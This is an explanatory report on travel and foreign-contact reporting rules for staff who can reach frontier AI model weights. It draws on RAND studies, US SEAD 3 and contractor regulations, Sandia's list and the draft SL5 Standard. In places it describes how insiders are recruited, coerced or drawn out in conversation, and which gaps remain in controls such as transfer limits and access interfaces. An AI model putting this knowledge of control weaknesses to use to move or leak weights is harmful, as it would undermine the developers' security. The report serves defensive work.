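# Travel notification and foreign-contact reporting for staff with access to frontier AI model weights

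## Why staff who can reach model weights are a target

Travel notification and foreign-contact reporting are part of personnel security, which deals with people who already have authorised access. Under a travel notification rule, an employee tells the security team about a trip before it starts but does not need the employer's permission. Under a contact rule, the employee reports any relationship with, or approach by, a foreign national that meets a stated threshold. Governments impose both rules on people with security clearances. Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) have a similar reason to consider such rules, because some of their employees can copy, move or alter the files that make up those models, and foreign intelligence services want those files.

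Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which give it its capabilities. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

### What a thief gets

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND. It concentrates on weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and years of refinement. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024, and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

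An attacker who steals the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working on defences against top-priority state attacks. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training that the developer added before release. The developer also cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used, cut off access by closing an account, or recall the file.

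In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto observed that a thief can use stolen AI code quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip maker's secrets must still build the hardware. However, serving a very large model to many users takes many AI chips, so a state with its own data centres gains far more from stealing weights than a small criminal group does.

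### Which jobs give weight access

Weight access means the ability to copy, move, change or run code directly on model weights. Using the company's chatbot does not give someone this access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the same task force, lists the kinds of work whose systems need direct access: training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (research into how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour). Infrastructure engineers should be counted with the staff who do this work, since they run the storage and computing clusters. So should security administrators, who may never open a weight file but manage encryption keys and control permissions. RAND accordingly puts changes to security-relevant code and configuration in the same class of sensitive interactions as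 touching the weights.

Experts disagree about how many people should have this access. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. In practice, security has sometimes been much looser than either group would like. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to end this.

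An invented firm will serve for worked examples. The illustrative company has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 can copy or move weights and 160 more run code on systems that hold them. Those 200 are the natural candidates for covered staff, the employees and contractors to whom reporting rules apply because of their access. (The draft SL5 Standard grades staff more finely, in five sensitivity levels.)

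### Two terabytes, or a few sentences

Suppose that the company's best model has one trillion parameters and that each takes two bytes to store:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Because no employee can memorize the weights, an adversary who wants them must first get something else from the employee. This may be the employee's credentials, an action such as starting or approving a transfer, or knowledge of where the copies are stored, who approves moving them, and what sets off an alarm.

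Unlike model weights, some algorithmic know-how can be explained in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the weights report, defines this know-how as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Participants in the report's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

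Stolen weights give the recipient one working model at once, with no further research. A stolen training method can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards, but only if the recipient has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The potential gain is large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

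The people who hold know-how and the people who can access the weights overlap only in part, which matters for the design of a reporting programme. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people as saying that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details behind many company projects. At a firm run that way, rules for 200 people would cover everyone who can take the weights but miss many of those who could give away the methods.

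### Four routes from a trip or a contact to a loss

Foreign travel or a foreign contact can lead to a loss in four ways: recruitment, coercion, elicitation and the compromise of a device. Experts disagree on how likely these are. In 2024, RAND's interviewees gave widely varying estimates for human-intelligence attacks, although they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. In the 2026 study, some 20 specialists consistently named human intelligence as the top threat to know-how. This ranking is based on their judgement, as nobody has a count of attempts.

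Recruitment often begins with a business or academic proposition, and seldom with a request for secrets. RAND notes that an adversary can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast may hear of a scheme to slow it down, and a payment can be disguised as a fee for trying out a new product. The Indian Express reported that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with an illegal-recording offence over a hidden recorder, and that a court filing described his regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. The charge is not espionage, and his lawyer called the allegations out of character.

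When an employee reports an odd offer early, the security team can check whether the company behind it exists, whether colleagues have had the same message, and whether the proposed work would require anything that only someone with weight access could supply. Most offers will presumably turn out to be genuine, and the employee can then carry on with a clear conscience. If the offer is not genuine, the employee can drop it before any money or favour has changed hands, and a dated record shows that they hid nothing.

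Coercion can work on people who have no sympathy for a foreign state and don't want its money. A state can jail people or threaten their friends and relatives. It can also create its own leverage. RAND describes an adversary who talks someone into one small improper act, such as copying a single file, and then threatens to expose them unless they continue. Axios's list of insider threats to AI firms included employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Someone with parents in such a country can be pressured without leaving California, and a visit home adds the chance of detention.

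If the employer knows about that visit in advance, it can suspend the traveller's weight access for the duration, so the traveller can truthfully tell an interrogator that they are unable to help. They can also agree on check-in times and a number to call. If a threat comes anyway, a prompt report lets the company withdraw access without accusing anyone, find a lawyer and involve the authorities. A blackmailer also has much less leverage once the victim has told the employer. Reporting is still least effective against this kind of pressure, because a company cannot protect a mother in another country, and an employee who expects a report to end their career has a strong reason to stay silent.

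Elicitation means drawing out sensitive information through conversation that seems ordinary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider AI researchers easy subjects because their field has a culture of open discussion and the border between publishable and protected detail is often unclear. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and, during small talk, asks about work. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* recounts another training story, this one about persistence, in which a US diplomat in Russia turns away a woman who arrives at his hotel room with champagne, then a second woman, then a young man. A travel rule alone would miss the playground approach, because no one in that scenario goes abroad.

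Conversations like these can give an adversary know-how, though not the weights themselves. They can also reveal who has access to the weights, who is unhappy at work and who is about to visit family. One curious parent proves nothing, but it is more suspicious if the same parent also approaches three colleagues. Only a team that collects all the reports can notice that pattern, warn others and work out what has already leaked. Reporting also helps the employee, who gets advice on how to deflect the next question. A slip they mention the next morning is easier to treat as an honest mistake than one investigators find a year later.

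The fourth route is through travellers' devices. RAND writes that states often gain access to these at airports, sometimes under the guise of a security inspection. Capable intelligence services can also reach a laptop left in a hotel room. Disk encryption helps but is not enough, because a hidden camera can record the password and an intruder may be able to copy the machine's working memory, which is usually unencrypted. The intruder can then steal saved credentials or tamper with the laptop before its owner takes it back to the office.

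The timing of the report matters most here. If employees report a trip before they leave, the company can keep credentials for the weights off anything they carry. If they report a suspicious search afterwards, the company can isolate the machine and cancel the credentials, ideally before anyone uses them, but it cannot undo any copying that has already happened. Reporting also protects employees, because a traveller without credentials cannot surrender them at a border, and if someone later misuses the account, the record of the search suggests that its owner was not responsible.

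### The attackers that each security level should stop

How much of this a company should prepare for depends on which attackers it expects. RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each. The 2026 study reproduces the definitions, including the size of operation each class can mount.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough scale of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 |
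| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
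| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 in full and still have little defence against its own staff. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Her guess is more than a year old, and she noted that no company publishes which level it has reached.

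Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve travel and contact rules for the higher levels of their parallel scale for know-how, with strict international travel policies and relationship reporting at level 4 and outright travel restrictions at level 5. The case for such rules therefore rests mainly on the threat from states. Under this scheme, a company worried only about criminals and disgruntled employees would spend its money on other measures first.

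### What technical controls narrow, and what they leave

Two-person authorisation means that no one can carry out a sensitive operation alone. This makes a single recruit less useful to an adversary, who must also recruit or deceive a second employee, and it greatly reduces the usefulness of a password taken from a copied laptop. It also gives staff some protection, because an intelligence service has less reason to threaten someone who cannot carry out the operation alone.

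Because the weights are so large, limiting the rate at which data can leave a system makes them slow to steal. If the system that holds the 2 TB model can send out no more than one megabyte per second, a full copy takes 23 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than six years. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit like this at the boundary of every weight enclave, an isolated zone for the systems that touch weights, so that theft over the network fails even when other defences have failed. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the idea. Some said it was extremely useful and need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

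Even a transfer limit that works as intended leaves security gaps that involve people. A written account of a new training method might take up only ten kilobytes, which could be sent out in one second at the slower rate. The draft SL5 Standard requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, so someone has to handle an encrypted copy of the entire model. An insider who wants to sabotage the weights doesn't need to send anything out. RAND also recommends software interfaces that let staff work with weights without reading them, but warns that these are easy to get wrong. For example, if a function returns a single weight, someone could extract all of them by calling it repeatedly. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have the most reason to approach the few employees who review this code, set the transfer limit or approve exceptions to it.

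These controls offer almost no protection against elicitation. A conversation at a conference dinner doesn't pass through any company system, so the security team will normally learn of it only if the employee mentions it.

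## How governments run reporting by cleared staff

In the United States, the duty to report foreign travel and contacts comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which took effect in June 2017. The directive applies mainly to people with a security clearance, a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Before SEAD 3, each agency had its own reporting rules. The directive set a common minimum, and agencies may require more.

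### Who has to report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the policy. According to ODNI's briefing on the rule, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, the policy covers federal employees, contractors, consultants and grant holders with access to classified information, as well as cleared people in state and local government, private firms, Congress and the courts. It also covers anyone who holds a "sensitive position" in or for a federal agency, meaning a job whose holder could materially damage national security, whether or not they see classified documents.

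The second category is the closer parallel to weight access, because an engineer who can copy a model's weights could do great harm without handling classified information. However, the category covers only work done in or for an agency, so an AI company's own jobs fall outside it.

Most private firms meet SEAD 3 through 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation for contractors that handle classified information. The Department of Defense (2020) wrote the directive's requirements into that regulation. The department's security arm, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), supervises the contractors under its authority. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2021-02* (2021) limits the regulation's SEAD 3 requirements to contractor staff who have a clearance or are being considered for one. Contractor staff who hold a sensitive position without a clearance must ask their government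 customer what to report.

### How the duties grow with the clearance

Holders of a Secret clearance report travel, foreign contacts and certain kinds of trouble. Top Secret holders also report their property, money and whom they live with. The table combines DCSA's letter with its *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*. For the Energy Department's access levels, the Secret column applies to "L" and the Top Secret column to "Q".

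| Subject | Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret only |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and contacts | Personal trips abroad; close or continuing ties to foreign nationals; contact with a foreign intelligence service | Foreign roommates |
| Foreign affiliations | Foreign citizenship; a foreign passport | Foreign bank accounts, property and business; voting in a foreign election; adopting a child who is not a US citizen |
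| Money | Bankruptcy; debts more than 120 days overdue | Garnished wages; unusual gains of $10,000 or more |
| Home life | | Marriage; a live-in partner |
| Conduct and approaches | Arrests; alcohol or drug treatment; attempted elicitation, blackmail or coercion; journalists seeking protected information | |

Most of the extra matters that people with Top Secret clearance must report would give a foreign state some leverage over them or reveal a payment that needs explaining. The $10,000 rule covers only windfalls, so DCSA's *32 CFR Part 117 NISPOM Rule*, a page of guidance for contractors, excludes an employer's bonus and an insurance payout.

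Under the same guidance, reporting duties depend on the clearance a person holds, even if their current work needs less. Someone eligible for Top Secret who reads only Secret papers still reports everything in both columns. By that logic, an engineer with permission to copy weights would stay under the fuller rules even in a month when she copied none.

### Reporting on colleagues

People with clearances must also report on each other. ODNI justifies this with past espionage cases in which co-workers had noticed odd behaviour but did not know how to report it, or to whom. They must report refusal to follow security rules, unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, crime and misuse of government computers. They must also report suspected mental health problems that might affect a colleague's ability to protect secrets, and anything else that raises doubts about whether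 a colleague should keep a clearance.

A person who fails to report facts about a co-worker may face action against their own clearance, according to the U.S. Army's *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts*. The Army also tries to reassure staff that a report need not lead to anything bad and that seeking treatment can count in a person's favour.

The current text of *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) bars contractors from sending the government reports based on rumour or innuendo. Even so, reporting on colleagues is probably the part of the system that a private employer would find hardest to copy. Engineers would have to judge one another's drinking, debts and state of mind, and a report made in bad faith could do real damage before anyone checked it.

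### Following one report

Suppose that an engineer at a defence contractor has a Top Secret clearance and is about to buy a holiday flat in Portugal.

1. She tells the facility security officer, the contractor's employee who manages security for classified work. She should do so before the purchase if she can, and otherwise as soon as possible. DCSA requires the contractor to have written procedures for receiving such reports. The details vary by agency: NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asks for a property's location, value, purpose and outstanding debt, and how the owner acquired it.
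2. The officer enters the report in the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), the Defense Department's system of record for clearances. Foreign property goes in as an incident. A marriage goes in as a routine report, and trips have a module of their own.
3. DCSA decides whether the purchase affects her clearance, using national guidelines that cover 13 areas of concern. It may want more information first. A modest flat with an ordinary mortgage will presumably change nothing, but the report stays on file.

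The contractor collects and forwards the report but does not decide whether she keeps her clearance. If she works for two contractors under the Defense Department, SEAD 3 requires only one report. A later employer can ask DCSA whether it already knows about the flat.

More serious cases call for additional reports. If the engineer meets someone she suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, the officer should also tell a DCSA counterintelligence agent directly. The contractor must promptly report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI in writing and send a copy to its supervising agency. Attempts to draw out classified information are reportable even if the person asking is American.

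The regulation cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports that the government requires. An AI company that voluntarily reported an employee could not assume the same protection.

Contractors must also keep track of employees who break the rules, to spot a pattern of carelessness or a possible insider threat. They must discipline employees on a graduated scale. When they report a violation to the government, they indicate whether it involved deliberate disregard, negligence or a pattern of poor judgement. A company designing its own programme could easily adopt that distinction, which would let its security team treat someone who forgot a form differently from someone who hid a relationship.

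These reporting rules are part of a wider insider-threat programme. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2026-01* (May 2026) consolidates the programme's minimum standards. A contractor must have a written plan and a named senior official with the authority to run the programme. That official must be a US citizen and hold a clearance at the facility's level. Cleared employees must take awareness training before they access classified information and every year afterwards. The contractor must also combine warning signs from different parts of the company and include the programme in its annual self-inspection.

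Contractors have a clear duty to send information to the government, but the policy on sharing insider-threat information is unfinished. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the committee where government and industry discuss these rules, an industry member complained that the policy had been stuck in development for more than three years (NISPPAC, 2026).

### A million people and one database

DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the cleared workforce in industry at more than one million people across 12,000 facilities. Contractors had to start most SEAD 3 reporting in August 2021, but the Defense Department delayed travel reports until 24 August 2022, more than five years after SEAD 3 took effect, while DCSA built a way to submit them in bulk. DCSA told contractors they did not need to keep records of trips taken before travel reporting began for later entry.

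Contractors can use the bulk tool to upload trips at intervals of up to 30 days, but employees must still tell their security officer on the original timetable. A week's holiday can therefore be over before it appears in DISS, so any useful warning has to come from the security officer.

An AI company has far fewer reports to record. If each of the illustrative company's 200 covered staff took three personal trips abroad a year, the security team would receive 600 notices, or about 12 a week, which a spreadsheet could hold. ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies* allowed agencies without a suitable database to use spreadsheets, email or paper in 2017, provided that the format was secure. ODNI also told them to expect no extra money. Reading each notice and deciding whether to act on it is work that is harder to reduce.

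### What stands behind the duty

The government knows a good deal about people before they file their first report. Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their lives, and investigators check the answers. In April to June 2026, DCSA investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform.

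After that, staff undergo continuous vetting, in which automated checks search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff when they find something. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an early case in which a check of criminal records found an arrest warrant for attempted murder over an incident from the previous day. Under the old system of periodic reinvestigations, the government might not have learned of such a warrant for years.

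In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced new rules for contractors, which it had set out in April in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). Periodic reinvestigations have ended, and everyone with a clearance must submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Both points were already in DCSA's 2022 guidance, which HSToday reproduced, so the change is smaller than the announcement suggests. The main difference is that the five years now run from the date of the last questionnaire instead of the date of enrolment in continuous vetting. At the end of June, DCSA withdrew its remaining reinvestigation products across government, with a few exceptions.

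Continuous vetting has its own difficulties. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", blaming delays in improving the system. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. According to ExecutiveGov, about 948,000 industry employees are enrolled, and unresolved alerts have kept some of them from moving to new jobs. A person still has to investigate these automated alerts, and the delay may harm employees who have done nothing wrong.

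The alerts also partly check whether staff report honestly. The council separates alerts about matters that the person or someone else had already reported from alerts about matters new to the government. An employee who hides an arrest therefore runs a real risk of discovery. But friendships and odd job offers rarely leave a trace in official records, so even the US government depends heavily on people choosing to mention them.

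Lying about foreign travel or contacts can be a crime. Under federal law, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction, which includes the clearance questionnaire, can face up to five years in prison. A late or missing report is more often an administrative matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that it may lead to discipline or loss of clearance. Staff who lose a clearance their job requires usually lose the job too.

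Courts offer little help to staff who are denied a clearance. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines, because of criminal convictions, a past drinking problem and his failure to disclose two earlier convictions when he applied. It then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance and had followed the required procedures, but could not review the substance of the Navy's security judgement. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the responsible agency should predict who might compromise secrets. People can still appeal within the executive branch, and courts may hear some constitutional claims.

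The deference in *Egan* applies only to the government. A company that withdraws an engineer's access to model weights acts as an employer, and *Egan* does not prevent a court from reviewing its reasons.

### Aftercare in the United Kingdom

British officials call the continuing supervision of vetted staff aftercare. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance*, a framework that the Ministry of Defence began to apply to contractors in late 2021, makes the employer responsible for much of it. When someone marries, divorces or has another relevant change in personal circumstances, a form goes to United Kingdom Security Vetting, which decides on clearances. Incidents go on a separate form, and people with Developed Vetting, a higher level of clearance, also have regular security appraisals. Employers must brief staff who travel to high-risk countries, but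 receive the official list of those countries only after passing their first assessment. The framework puts more weight on welfare than the American rules do. It calls for security, human resources and welfare teams to share relevant cases and to help people remain suitable for their clearance. It also recommends checking at least once a year that each person still needs their clearance. AI companies could adopt a similar check at little expense, and it could catch permissions that engineers keep but no longer use after changing teams.

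### Sandia's list as a model for a company

Sandia National Laboratories is the closest model for an AI company because a private employer collects the reports. A subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell runs this nuclear weapons laboratory for the US Energy Department. The laboratory's two-page *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2026), revised in June, has 46 numbered items, 40 for the whole workforce and six for managers.

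People who hold or have applied for a clearance must report all 40 items on Sandia's list. Sandia does not divide the items by clearance level, which makes the list longer for some people but easier to follow. The list includes traffic fines of $300 or more, legal name changes, hospital stays for mental health reasons, and close relatives who move to a country that the Energy Department considers sensitive. Most reports are due within two working days, compared with five days at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staff can begin any report through one phone number or email address, and they use an app for foreign travel and contacts.

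Fifteen of Sandia's 40 items also apply to staff who neither hold nor seek a clearance. These staff must report trips to sensitive countries and trips on which they expect to discuss sensitive subjects, but not an ordinary holiday in France. They must also report substantial relationships with foreign nationals, requests that look like elicitation, online events with foreign hosts, and research or recruitment programmes sponsored by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The same applies to a change of citizenship, a failed drug test, and workplace matters such as theft and security incidents. They do not have to report marriages, debts or foreign bank accounts.

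Managers must also tell the government when someone with a clearance leaves on bad terms, refuses to cooperate with a security request or no longer needs the clearance. If they decide, without instructions from the Energy Department, to restrict a person's access to classified material, they must report that too. The laboratory can evidently restrict access first and leave the government to decide on the clearance.

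This two-part list would suit an AI company because far more people know about its training methods than can take the weights. At the illustrative company, the 200 covered staff could follow fuller rules, while some of the other 1,800 could report only suspicious approaches and travel connected with sensitive work. Unlike the company, however, Sandia has a counterintelligence office and a government list of sensitive countries, and its uncleared employees work alongside colleagues who already report as part of their jobs.

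## Choosing which staff to cover

Sandia can tell who must file full reports by checking who has a clearance. An AI company has no list of cleared staff, so it must use its own systems to work out who can access the weights. Job titles are a poor guide, because a junior engineer who maintains the backup software may be able to read every weight file, while a famous researcher may never open one.

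Governments grade a job's risk before they investigate the person who will fill it. In this process, called position designation, an agency works out how much damage someone in the post could do through misconduct, and uses that to decide how deeply to investigate them. The US Department of Agriculture's *Position Sensitivity Code Field Description* lists a two-character code, with a digit for the grade, such as "critical sensitive" or "high risk", and a letter for whether the post is a computer job. An AI company can grade its jobs in a spreadsheet, but it first has to find out what each job lets someone do.

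### From a list of systems to a list of people

The security team should first compile a register of every place where the weights exist, including backups, saved versions from unfinished training runs, servers that run the model for customers, encrypted drives in transit and copies held by outside testers. For each entry, the team should identify everyone who can copy the weights, run code on the system, grant either ability to others or switch off the safeguards.

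Permission lists are a starting point for identifying who can copy the weights, but they leave out people who could do so through software. If an automated account can read the weights, anyone who can change the program it runs can in effect read them too.

Staff who can run code on a system that holds weights can often copy the weights, because their code can read the data it runs alongside. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues tries to prevent this by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and allowing only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed to run there. The people who approve and sign the code then hold much of this power, so they belong on the list too.

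Access can also come from an administrator who manages accounts, a manager who approves requests, or a help-desk worker who can reset the administrator's password. The team should treat anyone who can give themselves a permission as already having it.

Staff who can switch off safeguards are the easiest to overlook, because they may not be able to read the weights themselves. They can still raise the transfer limit, silence an alarm, delete logs or waive the two-person rule.

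Suppose a company keeps its best model in one storage location, and the permission list includes nine engineers and an automated backup account. Six other people can edit the backup program. Four administrators can add anyone to the permission list, two help-desk workers can reset those administrators' passwords, and three security engineers can turn off the alert for large transfers. If nobody appears twice, the number of staff to consider covering has grown from nine to 24. Some of the additions are easy to undo. For example, if resetting an administrator's password takes a second person from outside the help desk, neither help-desk worker can get in alone.

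The team should record the result against positions as well as names, so that people take on the reporting duty when they start a job and give it up when they leave. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to review each position's level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. Permissions change faster than job descriptions, so a yearly review of positions will miss some changes.

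### Contractors, data centres, executives and foreign offices

The same four questions apply to contractors as to employees. The draft SL5 Standard gives outside developers their own staff level, which seems right because a contractor's password opens the same files as an employee's.

It is harder to decide which cloud and data-centre staff to cover. A technician who pulls out an encrypted drive gains nothing without the key, but the weights must be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a program's memory from the machine's own operator, reduces this exposure but does not remove it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial suppliers of the technology exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Technicians who handle the AI chips should therefore stay on the list, along with any administrator at the cloud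 provider who controls the underlying machines.

An AI company's contract with a provider can require the provider to apply an equivalent rule to named posts and to give notice when someone new fills one, since the company cannot order another firm's employees to report their personal travel. If the provider refuses, the company can escort the provider's technicians and log what they do.

Seniority alone is not a reason to cover someone. A chief executive who has no credentials for the weights and no right to waive a control has none of the four powers, although she will know a good deal that would interest a foreign intelligence service. She may still have informal authority. If an engineer would switch off an alarm because she called and asked, then she can in effect switch it off, and so can anyone who imitates her voice convincingly. The company should either cover her or enforce a rule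 that no executive can order an exception alone. There is also a case for covering executives regardless of their powers, because engineers are unlikely to take a reporting rule seriously if their bosses are exempt.

Staff at foreign offices should come under the rules if they have access to model weights, but the rules then need to define "foreign". An engineer in Geneva may cross into France to buy groceries. A company could assign each employee a home country and agree a list of routine crossings that need no notice. Screening these employees is a bigger problem than deciding which trips they must report. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and international offices among their unresolved questions. A company can withhold weight access from an office until it can screen staff there to a common standard, although researchers at that office could not do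 some of the work they were hired for.

Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who should report, though it would be quicker to apply than the methods above. It would cover a foreign recruiter who cannot reach the weights and miss an American storage engineer who can. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting by The Information that US officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order.

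### The five levels in the draft SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard is the most detailed public attempt to adapt a clearance system to AI companies. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the same institute, lists a working group on personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances.

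Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to "covered models" and security-critical infrastructure. Covered models are those that pass a capability threshold the company sets. The standard describes only SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-5 (custody of weights), and leaves full definitions to a separate framework document. A company can still get a reasonable idea of the middle levels from their duties, since the access agreement that staff sign becomes stricter at each level.

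The illustrative company might sort its 2,000 employees as follows. The staff numbers and choice of jobs are invented, but the duties come from the draft.

| Level | Staff | Who they might be | What the access agreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-5 | 40 | Storage and cluster engineers, key administrators, staff who control transfer limits and alarms | Special protocols for custodians; restrictions after leaving |
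| SenL-4 | 160 | Staff who train, run, fine-tune or study the model on systems that hold weights | Travel notification; acknowledgement of two-person authorisation |
| SenL-3 | 300 | Researchers and managers who know the training methods but cannot reach the weights | Foreign-contact reporting; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-2 | 500 | Product engineers and others with internal technical access | No separate addition to SenL-1 |
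| SenL-1 | 1,000 | Sales, finance, recruitment and office staff | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |

Staff sign again each year, when their level changes, when the company rescreens them, and when the agreement itself changes.

The company screens all of these staff before they get access. In the March draft, staff at all five levels complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company checks the answers against sources a private firm may lawfully use. Staff at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are also interviewed, as are their referees. A company can grant provisional access while it finishes vetting, but only with extra controls to compensate.

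The company rescreens everyone at intervals that shorten from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. The next check comes sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring finds a warning sign. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to closely watching what custodians do on restricted systems. The US government waits five years between questionnaires, but it also has continuous vetting, which a company lacks.

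Screening the 1,000 people at SenL-1 every 18 months takes about 667 checks a year, and screening the 40 at SenL-5 every 13 months takes about 37. The draft gives no intervals for the middle levels, but if they fall between those two, the whole company needs roughly 1,340 to 1,590 checks a year, or 26 to 31 a week. That is more than twice the 12 travel notices a week that the 200 covered staff would send. A company with limited money might reasonably question whether its finance department needs to fill in a version of the SF-86.

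The draft's escort rules could also increase the number of staff at the top level. Its most protected rooms, called Red Zones, contain all the hardware and workstations of the SL5 network. Only SenL-5 staff may enter these rooms without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If the illustrative company's 160 SenL-4 employees all worked in Red Zones at once, each of the 40 custodians would have to escort four of them all day. At least one custodian must also take part in every two-person authorisation involving weights. The company would probably promote many of the 160 to SenL-5, or redesign their work so that they rarely needed to enter.

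The document includes only measures that take years to prepare. It is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect significant revision, so all of this may change. They thank, among others, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former holder of that post at Google DeepMind, but note that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The acknowledgments also do not show that these people's employers have adopted any of the rules.

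The March text on screening may already have been revised. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates a web edition to 4 June 2026, though that edition is on what looks like a test site and may not be official. In it, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* keeps the 18- and 13-month intervals but no longer mentions the Private SF-86, and adds a formal partnership with government as an alternative to the five levels. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, in the same edition, still lists screening at international offices as unresolved.

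### Why contacts come before travel

Thiergart and colleagues do not explain why contact reporting starts at SenL-3 and travel notification only at SenL-4. The order fits what staff at each level could give away. If SenL-3 staff know how the company trains its models but cannot reach the weights, the main danger is that they reveal what they know in conversation, which can happen as easily at home as abroad.

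The added dangers of travel matter most when the traveller's credentials or approval could help someone move the weights. If a SenL-4 engineer reports a trip in advance, the company can suspend her access before she leaves. A SenL-3 researcher has no such access to suspend, so the security team could do less in response to the same notice.

Other schemes introduce both duties together, as SEAD 3 does for Secret clearances and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do at level 4 of their scale. One could even argue for introducing travel reporting first, since a trip has a destination and two dates and takes a minute to report. To report a contact, an employee must judge whether a friendship has become close enough to count, then give an employer the name of someone who never agreed to be reported.

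The draft's order still seems better for protecting weights, but it leaves a gap when a researcher who knows the training methods goes abroad to lecture on a related subject. Sandia's narrower travel rule for staff without clearances would close most of that gap.

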